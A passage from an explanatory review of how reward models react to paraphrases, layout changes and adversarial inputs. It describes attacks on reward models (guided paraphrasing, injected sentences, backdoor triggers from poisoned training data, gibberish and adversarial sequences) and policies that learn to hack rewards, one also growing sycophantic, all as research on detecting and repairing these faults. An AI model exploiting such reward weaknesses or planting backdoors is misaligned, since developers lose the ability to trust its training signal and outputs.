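On chat questions, 22 of the 26 models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one kind of rewrite. Synonyms affected 20 of them, and translating the responses affected all 22. The researchers write that 21 models failed on both prompt changes and response changes, but their table shows 15. Changes to the responses had a larger effect than changes to the prompt, and models were steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety. Some loss of confidence may be reasonable, because if someone asks a question in English and both answers are in a language they can't read, it matters less which one wins.

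Newer models weren't always steadier. For Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of synonyms was 0.435 in version 0.2 and 0.449 in the later V2.

A good result on this test is limited evidence of smoothness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was one of the four models with no significant loss, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 68% under paraphrase in reWordBench. The two tests used different questions and rewrites. Zang and colleagues also count only losses of confidence as failures, but a rise matters as much as a fall for smoothness. When both responses changed to a structured layout, the Skywork V2 model became *more* confident in the better one, with an effect of 0.489.

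By contrast, the more recent *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by an individual user's requirements, and reports that their preferences stayed the same when a language model paraphrased every response. But the comparison uses average accuracy, so the models could still have reversed their ranking of some pairs, with the gains and losses in accuracy cancelling out.

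### Similar questions that need different answers

The failures so far are cases of oversensitivity, in which a model gives different rewards to inputs that people rate as equally good. A model can also be undersensitive, giving nearly equal rewards to inputs that people rate as clearly different in quality. Both need testing, because a model that gave every input the same reward would pass every test for oversensitivity.

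*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether reward models' scores reflect small changes that matter. Its benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs questions that look alike but need different answers. For example, the primary colours are cyan, magenta and yellow in subtractive colour models, but red, green and blue in additive ones. The researchers drew the pairs from four data sets, covering question answering, translation, summarising and paraphrasing, and kept those with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

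Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the two prompts and $y_A$ and $y_B$ their correct responses. Response consistency is how often the model prefers the right response to a given prompt, and instruction consistency is how often it prefers the right prompt for a given response:

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A).$$

Reward models based on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, about the same as guessing. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%. The same reward models scored 75.6% on ordinary preference pairs, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

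The instruction score deserves less weight, because it compares rewards across prompts, and each prompt has its own free constant. A fairer test would add up the right response's lead under each prompt, which cancels the constants:

$$\big[r(x_A,y_A) - r(x_A,y_B)\big] + \big[r(x_B,y_B) - r(x_B,y_A)\big] > 0.$$

Response consistency doesn't have this problem, but a score near 50% doesn't prove that the rewards were nearly equal. Large gaps in random directions would give the same score.

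Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. One learned from a standard reward model and the other from a reward model fine-tuned on contrasting questions. Such fine-tuning raised response consistency to 64.2% on average across the four data sets. On 500 test questions, human raters gave the chatbot trained with the fine-tuned reward model 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the other, with almost no difference in relevance or factual accuracy. The fine-tuned reward model had also learned from different examples, so greater consistency may not explain the whole improvement.

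These results are from 2023 models, and later ones are much better at telling similar responses apart. On RewardBench's Python items, where the two programs can be nearly identical, seven of the ten models Wu and colleagues tested chose the correct program 93% to 99% of the time. The misleading comments show that this ability is fragile.

### Estimating a Lipschitz constant from pairs

Counting changes in ranking doesn't show how steeply the reward changes. To estimate that, a researcher can score many pairs of inputs, divide each difference in reward (in standard deviations of the rewards) by the distance between the inputs, and take the largest ratio. This empirical Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the true one, since untested pairs might have higher ratios.

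Changes of order also put a lower limit on the constant. If a preference with margin $m$ flips when its two responses move by distances $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the no-flip condition given earlier must have failed, so

$$L \ge \frac{m}{\delta_1 + \delta_2}.$$

If a two-point lead in reward disappears when each response is replaced by a rewrite at a distance of 0.05, $L$ is at least 20. Calculating this bound for reWordBench would require collecting human ratings of how far each rewrite is from its original.

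The ratio of reward difference to rated distance is hardest to measure for very similar pairs. If raters put a paraphrase at a distance of 0.02 when it should be at 0.01, the ratio halves. If they put it at zero, any difference in reward makes the ratio infinite. For these pairs, it makes more sense to report the difference in reward directly.

The result also depends on the summary statistic. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs of paraphrases, all 0.05 apart. The rewards differ by 0.05 points in 980 pairs, by half a point in 19, and by three points in one. Dividing these differences by the distance gives ratios of 1, 10 and 60. The mean ratio is 1.23, the 99th percentile is 10 and the maximum is 60. The mean describes ordinary use, the 99th percentile is steadier than the maximum for comparing models, and the maximum matters most for optimisation. If one response in a thousand has a greatly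 inflated score, the chance of finding at least one is 6% in a set of 64 responses and 63% in a set of 1,000.

*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* reports all three statistics for four functions that score images. The generator turns noise into a picture over many steps and predicts the finished picture at each one. The researchers compared 156,800 pairs of predictions, each pair from different steps of the same run, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the ratios multiplied by 10,000.

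| Reward function | Maximum | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 25.4 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| ImageReward | 24.6 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| HPSv2 | 24.8 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| PickScore | 18.1 | 8.7 | 2.4 |

PickScore is the smoothest by the maximum, HPSv2 by the 99th percentile, and ImageReward by the mean. Anyone who claims that one reward model is smoother than another therefore has to say which statistic they used.

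The maximum ratios, 0.0018 to 0.0025, depend on the units of distance, so a small ratio can still allow a large difference in reward. If two pictures are 100 units apart, a ratio of 0.0025 allows their rewards to differ by a quarter of the full range. The distance is the generator's own measure, not a human judgment of similarity. The pairs are also successive drafts of one picture, so they provide little evidence about the unusual pictures a policy might find by optimising.

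### Language models as judges

Many developers use a general-purpose language model as a judge, giving it written instructions for scoring responses. The wording of those instructions can also affect the verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this with 880 items, each under two versions of the instructions that differ only in wording. The test measures only stability, so a judge that makes the same mistake under both versions gets full marks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses five similar rubrics to score the same answer.

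A judge can also give different verdicts on exactly the same input, and subtracting this noise can mislead. Suppose one yes-or-no judge agrees with itself 60% of the time on identical prompts and 55% of the time across two wordings, while a second judge agrees with itself 98% and 80% of the time. Subtracting the noise leaves a wording effect of 5 points for the first judge and 18 for the second, so the first looks less sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* warns about this problem, which arises because a judge that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts has little room for its agreement to fall further.

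*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that newer models have since overtaken: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama Maverick. To test for oversensitivity, it changed only a response's layout, wording or length, which should not affect the score. It tested for undersensitivity with rewrites that broke the scoring rules and so should have changed the score. Checking each response's own score can reveal a bonus for style that a test of rankings would miss.

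No judge was reliable on every benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks with layout tests, changes to blank lines, spacing and indentation caused the most errors on average. Gemini had the worst result for paraphrases, 40% on student essays, but that was only four essays out of ten. The judges marked essays from 1 to 6, and Gemini's marks on this benchmark were off by about a third of a point on average, so most of its errors were probably small.

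Dev and colleagues also edited records of AI agents at work. When they introduced violations into 16 records, three judges each gave the right verdict on 14, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this test, did so on 11. When they edited 16 records to comply with the rules, Gemini judged 12 correctly and the other three judges got 15 each right. With so few records, chance could explain much of the difference between judges, but Claude's errors were mostly missed violations and Gemini's were mostly false alarms.

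Making a reward model less sensitive to every change would reduce errors from harmless rewrites, but the model would miss more real differences in quality. The important measure is the ratio of the reward change from a harmless rewrite to the change from a real difference in quality. If a paraphrase moves the reward by 0.2 points and a serious error moves it by 2, the ratio is 0.1. In the programs with misleading comments, the ratio was above 1 whenever the comments reversed a correct ranking, because their combined effect had to be larger than the working program's original lead in reward.

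## How do adversarial inputs break a reward model?

An adversarial input is one that a person or program found by searching for inputs that a reward model scores wrongly. The rewrites in reWordBench are different because nobody designed them to fool a particular reward model. Training a policy involves a search similar to an attacker's, but without hostile intent, so attacks give some idea of what training might find.

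These searches find two kinds of fault that people often confuse. A near failure is a sharp change in reward close to a normal input, as when someone changes a few words of a good answer and its score falls below that of a worse one. A far failure is a wrongly high score for a response unlike anything in the training data, such as a page of gibberish. Only the near failure violates local smoothness, since a reward model could give the same high score to a whole region of nonsense and be wrong about every response there.

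The Lipschitz condition treats the two very differently. If the reward model scores a familiar response $a$ correctly, the score of any other response $b$ satisfies

$$r(b) \le r(a) + L \cdot d(a,b).$$

The condition limits the rewards of paraphrases much more tightly than those of strange responses. With $L = 2$ and $r(a) = 0$, a paraphrase at distance 0.05 from $a$ can score at most 0.1, but gibberish at distance 1 can score as much as 2.

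### Why a small rewrite can reverse a preference

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the reward depends on those numbers. The gradient $g_i$ shows how fast the reward changes as the numbers for word $i$ change, and in which direction it rises fastest. If a synonym moves the numbers for word $i$ by $\Delta_i$, the total effect of a rewrite is roughly

$$\Delta r \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta_i.$$

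The approximation is crude because swapping a word is not a tiny step. But it shows that a single synonym can noticeably change the score where the gradient is steep.

A targeted rewrite can change the reward much more than a random one because its effects add up instead of canceling. Suppose 16 words in a response each have one synonym that would raise the reward by 0.1 points and another that would lower it by 0.1. If someone picks synonyms at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the reward typically changes by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.4$ points. If they pick only the synonyms that lower the reward, it falls by 1.6 points. Raising the reward of a worse response by the same amount would close a gap of 3.2 points, enough to overturn a preference that the model held with 96% confidence. A reward model can therefore do well on random rewrites and still be easy to attack.

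### Searching for reversals

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the near failure a precise definition. A rewrite counts as meaning-preserving if the responses keep their substantive content and people still prefer the same one. The reward model is unstable on a pair if at least one such rewrite, marked here with a tilde, reverses an order that it had right:

$$r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) \quad \text{yet} \quad r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) < r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l).$$

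Adversarial robustness is a worst-case property, since a single bad rewrite is enough to violate it. The Lipschitz constant is also a worst-case measure, but it depends on how much the rewrite changed the text, while adversarial robustness does not.

The researchers tried three kinds of change:

- In guided paraphrasing, gradients identify the words to which the score is most sensitive, and GPT-4o rewords both responses at those places. The process repeats up to 15 times and stops as soon as the order reverses.
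- In pattern injection, the better response gets an extra sentence warning readers about it, and the worse one gets a sentence of praise.
- In a backdoor attack, a trigger word goes into the prompt. This relies on earlier sabotage of the training data.

The attacks targeted four reward models. Two are Skywork V2 models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 4B. The others are Beaver-7B, which was designed with safety in mind, and Poisoned-Reward-7B, which was trained on data with 10% of the examples deliberately corrupted. The test pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit popular misconceptions. The reversal rates include only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the attack.

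| Reward model | Data | Correct before attack | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added sentences | Reversed by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | – |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% | – |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | – |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% | – |
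| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | – |
| Beaver-7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% | – |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Harmlessness | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | TruthfulQA | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 96.9% |

The harmlessness figures are more trustworthy than the TruthfulQA figures. Three of the models did far worse than guessing on TruthfulQA before the attack, so their high reversal rates apply only to the small minority of pairs they had ranked correctly. The Llama-based Skywork model ranked 28.4% of pairs correctly, and the attack reversed 63.1% of those, or about 18% of all pairs. The low starting accuracy also casts some doubt on the labels. The researchers marked a generated answer as wrong if an automatic measure found it too unlike the reference answers, so they could have marked a correct answer wrong because it was worded differently.

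The paraphrase search is also less targeted than the example with 16 words. It uses gradients to find where the score is sensitive, but GPT-4o isn't given information about which synonyms would move the score in the right direction. The search keeps every rewording and checks whether the order has flipped, so it succeeds partly because it makes many attempts. If each version had an independent 3.5% chance of reversing the order, at least one of 15 versions would do so for 41% of pairs.

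Fifteen rounds of rewording can also drift from the original. The definition requires that people still prefer the same response after the rewrite, but the study relied on instructions to GPT-4o to ensure this and reports no check by human raters. In its published example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to feel better becomes rather flippant, so the lower score may be partly deserved. The added sentences are even less certain to preserve the preference, because a warning attached to one answer gives readers some reason to prefer the other. The true rate of undeserved reversals is probably lower than the table suggests, but it would have to be much lower to be reassuring.

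### Looking for the fault inside the model

The researchers then asked whether the reversed pairs leave a trace in the reward model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes an activation vector $h$ as a long list of features $z$, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the original activations from the features, and the second penalises active features, so most stay at zero. In a model's ordinary activations, each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse feature more often corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a tone or a topic.

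For each pair, the researchers averaged the 16,384 sparse features over the words of each response, took the difference between the two responses, and trained a small classifier to distinguish original pairs from successfully attacked ones. On the Llama-based Skywork model and the harmlessness data, this classifier detected paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy, while one trained on the raw activations reached 50.9%, about chance. The gap was similar for the other three models.

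A likely reason is that the autoencoder computes its features from those same activations word by word, before the averaging. A feature that fires on two words and is zero elsewhere still shows up in the average, while positive and negative raw activations can cancel out.

It is less clear what the classifier detects. Its task was to separate originals from paraphrases that reversed the order, not to separate those paraphrases from ones that preserved it, so it could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, compared with 53.5% for raw activations. Some of the signal was therefore specific to GPT-4o, and the rest may indicate paraphrasing in general rather than instability.

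### Two repairs and their uneven results

The study offers two ways to repair a reward model without retraining it. Feature suppression finds the 200 sparse features that attacks raise the most and removes their contribution when the model scores a response. Residual correction leaves the activations unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of the sparse features to the reward. The weights are trained on attacked pairs, with the aim of scoring the better response at least one point higher than the other, and a penalty keeps the correction close to zero on the original pairs.

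The table gives the share of reversed harmlessness pairs that each repair put back in the right order.

| Reward model | Paraphrase, suppression | Paraphrase, correction | Added sentences, suppression | Added sentences, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 29.5% | 20.5% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | 44.0% | 33.3% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Beaver-7B | 25.5% | 65.3% | 39.3% | 100% |
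| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 35.4% | 26.6% | 50.4% | 92.0% |

Correction works well against added sentences, which follow a few fixed templates. On three of the four models, it recovers only a fifth to a third of the paraphrased pairs. It did better with paraphrases on TruthfulQA, recovering 52% to 82%, but each of those tests had fewer than 60 pairs. The ranking reverses for the trigger word, where suppression restores 95.1% of pairs and correction only 21.3%.

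A control experiment on the poisoned model explains part of the weakness. Suppressing 200 randomly chosen features recovered 34.8% of the paraphrased pairs, about as many as suppressing the 200 suspect features. Suppressing the suspect features worked better than suppressing random ones for added sentences (50.4% against 27.0%), and the gap was largest for the trigger (95.1% against 14.1%). The researchers think that paraphrasing disturbs features that also carry legitimate meaning, so the bad signal is hard to remove on its own.

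Suppression also made the reward models less accurate on ordinary inputs. On the Llama-based model, it broke 14% of the unaltered pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%. On the Qwen-based model, it lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0% to 59.6%. Correction left those scores almost unchanged.

### Wrongly high scores far from the data

To look for far failures, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write responses that one reward model likes and another does not. Their method, Adv-RM, maximises

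$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

where $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is a second one, and $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives an ordinary policy's responses to the prompt. Suppose $\lambda = 2$. A response that both models score at 1 is worth $1 - 2 = -1$ to the attacker, and one that scores 1 and $-2$ is worth $1 + 4 = 5$. Giving the second model the larger weight steers the search away from good responses that both models like to different degrees.

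The method treats strong disagreement as a sign that a response is both unusual and bad. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, that was true only at the extremes. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was $-0.05$ for ordinary responses and $-0.70$ for the attacker's responses.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models and asked judges to compare each adversarial response with an ordinary one. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred a response that the judge considered worse.

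| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from about 50 pairs per model, so they could be off by about ten points. The 24% is the outlier, and the researchers suggest that model judges can overrate the same responses that the reward model does. If so, a developer who uses another language model to check for reward hacking may miss much of it.

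Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model gave them to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others.

Some of these faults are not very far from normal text. Suppose someone removed the nonsense from a long answer one sentence at a time and the score hardly changed. The reward model would be undersensitive, but a smoothness test would miss the fault because the score never jumps steeply.

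Attacks can also use text that is much further from ordinary language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used only the reward model's scores as feedback to train an attacker whose output is recognisable gibberish. Their main target was the Llama-based Skywork V2 model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 points and the gibberish 33.6 or 43.8, depending on the version of the attack. In the stronger version, all 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

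Random gibberish averaged $-3.4$ and never outscored GPT-5. Distance from the training data is therefore not enough to explain the failure, since this reward model correctly gives most nonsense a low score. Optimisation finds the rare nonsense that scores too high, so testing a reward model on random strange inputs gives little protection.

The reward also changed sharply around this gibberish. In the weaker version of the attack, cutting off the last eighth of the text lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7. People would presumably find both versions equally worthless, so this failure is far from ordinary responses and also involves a steep jump between similar inputs. A smoothness requirement would cover that jump only if it applied to gibberish, and a developer who checks only paraphrases of ordinary responses would miss it.

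### Why the success rates seem to conflict

Bukharin and colleagues also tested TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms. On 128 test prompts in their synthetic set-up, it succeeded 18.8% of the time under a loose criterion and never under a strict one. Guided paraphrases in another study reversed 31% to 53% of correct preferences on the harmlessness data, but that study defined success differently.

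| Criterion | What the reward model must do | What must be true of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Loose, Adv-RM | Score the first response above the second | The first is worse than the second |
| Strict, Adv-RM | Score the response above an ordinary policy's average | It lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average |
| Preference instability | Reverse an order that it had right | The better response remains better |

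The strict criterion requires a terrible response with a good score. Synonym swaps barely change a response's quality, so they can hardly meet this criterion, however unstable the reward model is. The result of zero shows that synonym swaps don't turn ordinary answers into far failures, but it isn't evidence that a reward model resists near failures.

The loose criterion is also a poor test for near failures. Bukharin and colleagues compared each altered response with the original, and an attack succeeded only if the reward model preferred the altered version while the gold model preferred the original. If swapping in synonyms didn't change the quality of the response, neither version would be better, so the reward model couldn't prefer the wrong one. The gold model's preference between two nearly identical texts can also be little more than noise, which is why the researchers added the strict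 criterion.

Guided paraphrasing rewords two different responses and only has to shift their scores enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose a good answer scores 1.0 and a mediocre one 0.6. If rewording lowers the first score to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.8, the preference has reversed, although neither answer has become better or worse. The two sets of results are compatible, and a developer needs both kinds of test.

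### Retraining on what the attack finds

The far failures that Adv-RM finds can serve as training data. For each one, Bukharin and colleagues made a new preference pair with an above-average ordinary response as the winner and the adversarial response as the loser. No person had to label these pairs, because the attack succeeds often enough that the loser is nearly always worse. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. After two rounds of this process, the attack stopped working.

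A policy trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against a conventional model. Its best result was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that its performance declined later. That would help little if developers could tell exactly when to stop training, but this is hard to do without human ratings.

The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which the researchers attributed to the pairs being too similar. The method also can't find bad responses that both reward models score highly. And as the gibberish results show, a different attack may still succeed even if one attack fails after two rounds.

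Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged. They train one policy, the hacker, to find weaknesses in it and a second model, the auditor, to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal representations. A hacker trained to cheat on coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy, and an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Exploits may therefore have more in common across tasks than the failed transfers between reward models suggest.

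### Answers that only look right

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of flaws more likely to fool a careful reader than gibberish or missing punctuation. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that keeps its length, structure and tone but contains one deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument, and agreement with a user who is wrong. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance, and two lawyers wrote or revised the good responses in those pairs.

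Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but some results were much worse. For example, one model chose correctly only 21% of the time when the hacked response was a legal answer without its necessary caveats. The responses in these pairs have similar wording but very different value, so the fault is undersensitivity.

Liu and colleagues' repair edits only $w$, the weights of the reward model's final linear layer. For several kinds of flaw on which a model does badly, they take the pairs that fool it and compute the average shift in representation from the good response to the hacked one. These shifts span a small subspace. With $P$ as the projection onto it, the new weights are

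$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and hacked responses differ from good ones along the first axis. With $\alpha = 1$ the new weights are $(0, 4)$, and the reward no longer depends on that axis. With $\alpha = 1.5$ they are $(-1.5, 4)$, and the reward falls as a response moves in the hacked direction. Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 2.5 for the eight models, so every edited model penalises the direction it used to reward.

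The share of correct choices rose by an average of 24 points on the kinds of flaw that the edit targeted, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 21). On the other kinds, five models improved slightly and three lost up to two points, although the text reports that all eight improved. Scores on RM-Bench mostly rose too, but the researchers had used RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't a fully independent test.

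Removing only a general direction for style and polish had almost no effect on average, so the models' mistakes involve more than overrating well-presented answers. Nobody has yet trained a policy against an edited reward model, and a policy might exploit a direction that the edit did not remove.

### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, usually in mathematics, instead of only the whole response. This gives a policy more guidance but also more scores to exploit. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 4,687 solutions, using changes that don't affect the final answer: extra steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps, and expressions of confidence.

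Extra steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, then adding $m$ steps to the original $k$ changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{r}_{\text{new}} - \bar{r}),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the old average and $\bar{r}_{\text{new}}$ the average score of the added steps. Take six steps that average 0.7 and add three safe restatements that score 0.95. The solution's score rises by 0.08 with no new mathematics in it.

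Extra steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to the order of steps. Reordering them lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23. Human checkers found that 11% of the reordered solutions they examined were no longer valid, and the researchers removed these before computing their results.

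In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rewording, lengthening or shortening steps changed the same Qwen model's scores by only about 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored each solution by its lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise unless they also change how the model scores the other steps. How a developer combines step scores can therefore matter as much as the reward model itself.

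In the same study, the Skywork model's scores were nearly as steady under rewording, but they also changed too little when an error was introduced. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered its score by only 0.15 on average.

Tiwari and colleagues then searched for short text sequences that raise the scores of faulty solutions. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, one sequence raised the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. When they varied the sequence slightly, the score stayed high over a region about twice as large as the one around random text. The reward was therefore locally smooth and wrong, although the test used only eight solutions and measured distance with a measure taken from the model itself. The same search hardly worked on a larger Skywork model, and the sequences it found on the Qwen model did not transfer to new problems.

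Finally, they trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as its only source of reward. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. A policy this small would struggle with AIME under any reward, so the rise in reward without a comparable rise in accuracy is stronger evidence than the low accuracy itself.

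The researchers also reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so wording accounted for 43% of the trained policy's gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores. The two results come from models of different sizes, but they suggest that optimisation can lead a policy to produce solutions whose scores depend much more on wording than those of the solutions developers use to test smoothness.

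## How can a reward model be trained to be smoother?

A developer can build the Lipschitz condition into training by adding a smoothness penalty to the loss. Given a human distance $d(a,b)$ for each pair of inputs, a natural choice is

$$\alpha\,\max\big(0,\;|r(a)-r(b)| - L\,d(a,b)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $L = 2$ and two responses 0.1 apart, a reward difference of 0.6 exceeds the limit of 0.2 by 0.4 and costs $0.16\alpha$. Nobody appears to have trained a language reward model on graded human distances in this way. Existing methods use cheaper substitutes, and the closest of these is an automatic paraphrase, which counts as being at distance zero from its original.

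### Penalising score gaps between paraphrases

At distance zero the penalty is simply the squared gap between two scores. Wu and colleagues used it to train a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with human ratings. They had Llama-3-70B-instruct paraphrase every response and then minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha = 10$. They left the prompts alone, because paraphrasing those too worked less well in early tests.

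A simpler option is data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more training example with the same rating:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2.$$

The two losses can rank models differently. Suppose people rated a response 3. Model A scores it 3.0 but scores its paraphrase 2.4, while model B scores both 2.5. With augmentation, A has the lower loss, at 0.36 compared with 0.50 for B. With the penalised loss, B has the lower loss, at 0.25 compared with 3.60 for A, even though B is less accurate on the original response.

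Augmentation does contain a weak version of the penalty. If $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the errors on the original and the paraphrase, then

$$e^2 + \tilde e^2 = 2\Big(\frac{e+\tilde e}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(e-\tilde e)^2.$$

The last term is half the squared gap between the two scores, so $\alpha = 10$ penalises the gap twenty times as heavily.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better response first on the original RewardBench items and on the rewritten items in reWordBench.

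| Category | Standard training | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

In Chat, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from better accuracy on the rewritten items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. In Safety, the drop shrank only because accuracy on the originals fell, and the penalised model did worse than the standard one even on the rewritten items. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. But it also has no explicit coding or mathematics examples, and the penalised model still improved on rewritten reasoning items.

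They regard accuracy on the rewritten items as the better measure of quality, because a reward model can do well on the originals by exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If the standard model owed some of its 93.6% to such quirks, the 3.1-point loss matters less than it seems to, but these results don't show how much of the loss came from exploiting quirks less and how much from judging responses less well.

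The penalty helped with rewrites the model had never trained on. Excluding paraphrases, the drop in Chat fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. For one very different rewrite, which inserts the better response before the prompt and tells the model to ignore it, larger values of $\alpha$ gave steadily smaller drops. The effect on paraphrases was less consistent. The drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 in Chat Hard.

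A squared penalty also tends to shrink the rewards. Suppose a model fits the human ratings perfectly, the ratings have variance $V$, and the average squared gap between paraphrases is $G$. Multiplying every reward's distance from the mean by $c$ gives a loss of $(1-c)^2V + \alpha c^2G$, which is smallest at

$$c = \frac{V}{V+\alpha G}.$$

With $V = 1$, $G = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 10$, the best choice is to shrink all differences by a third. This shrinkage doesn't affect the accuracy figures above, but it would affect a comparison of raw reward gaps.

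Wu and colleagues also used the penalised model to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt and, in a second test, fine-tuned a policy on the responses it had picked. A language model acting as judge preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of responses of nearly equal length, the figures were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. Each of these three figures comes from 100 to 250 pairs, so the margin of error is at least six points and the 52% could easily be chance.

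The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so it and the reward model may make the same mistakes about which differences matter. These comparisons also left out the reward model trained by augmentation, so some of the gain might come from the extra paraphrases rather than the penalty.

### Averaging the scores of similar responses

Shen and colleagues tried two lighter methods in 2023. In the first, they made five versions of each training pair by swapping in synonyms, picked one that lay at the edge of the group in an embedding space, and trained on it in place of the original. This adds variety to the training data without adding examples.

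Their other method leaves the trained model alone and smooths its output. It finds training examples whose cosine similarity to the new input is above 0.95 and takes an average of all their rewards, weighted by similarity. Suppose a response scores 2.0, and two neighbours with similarity 0.96 score 1.0 and 1.2. The new score is

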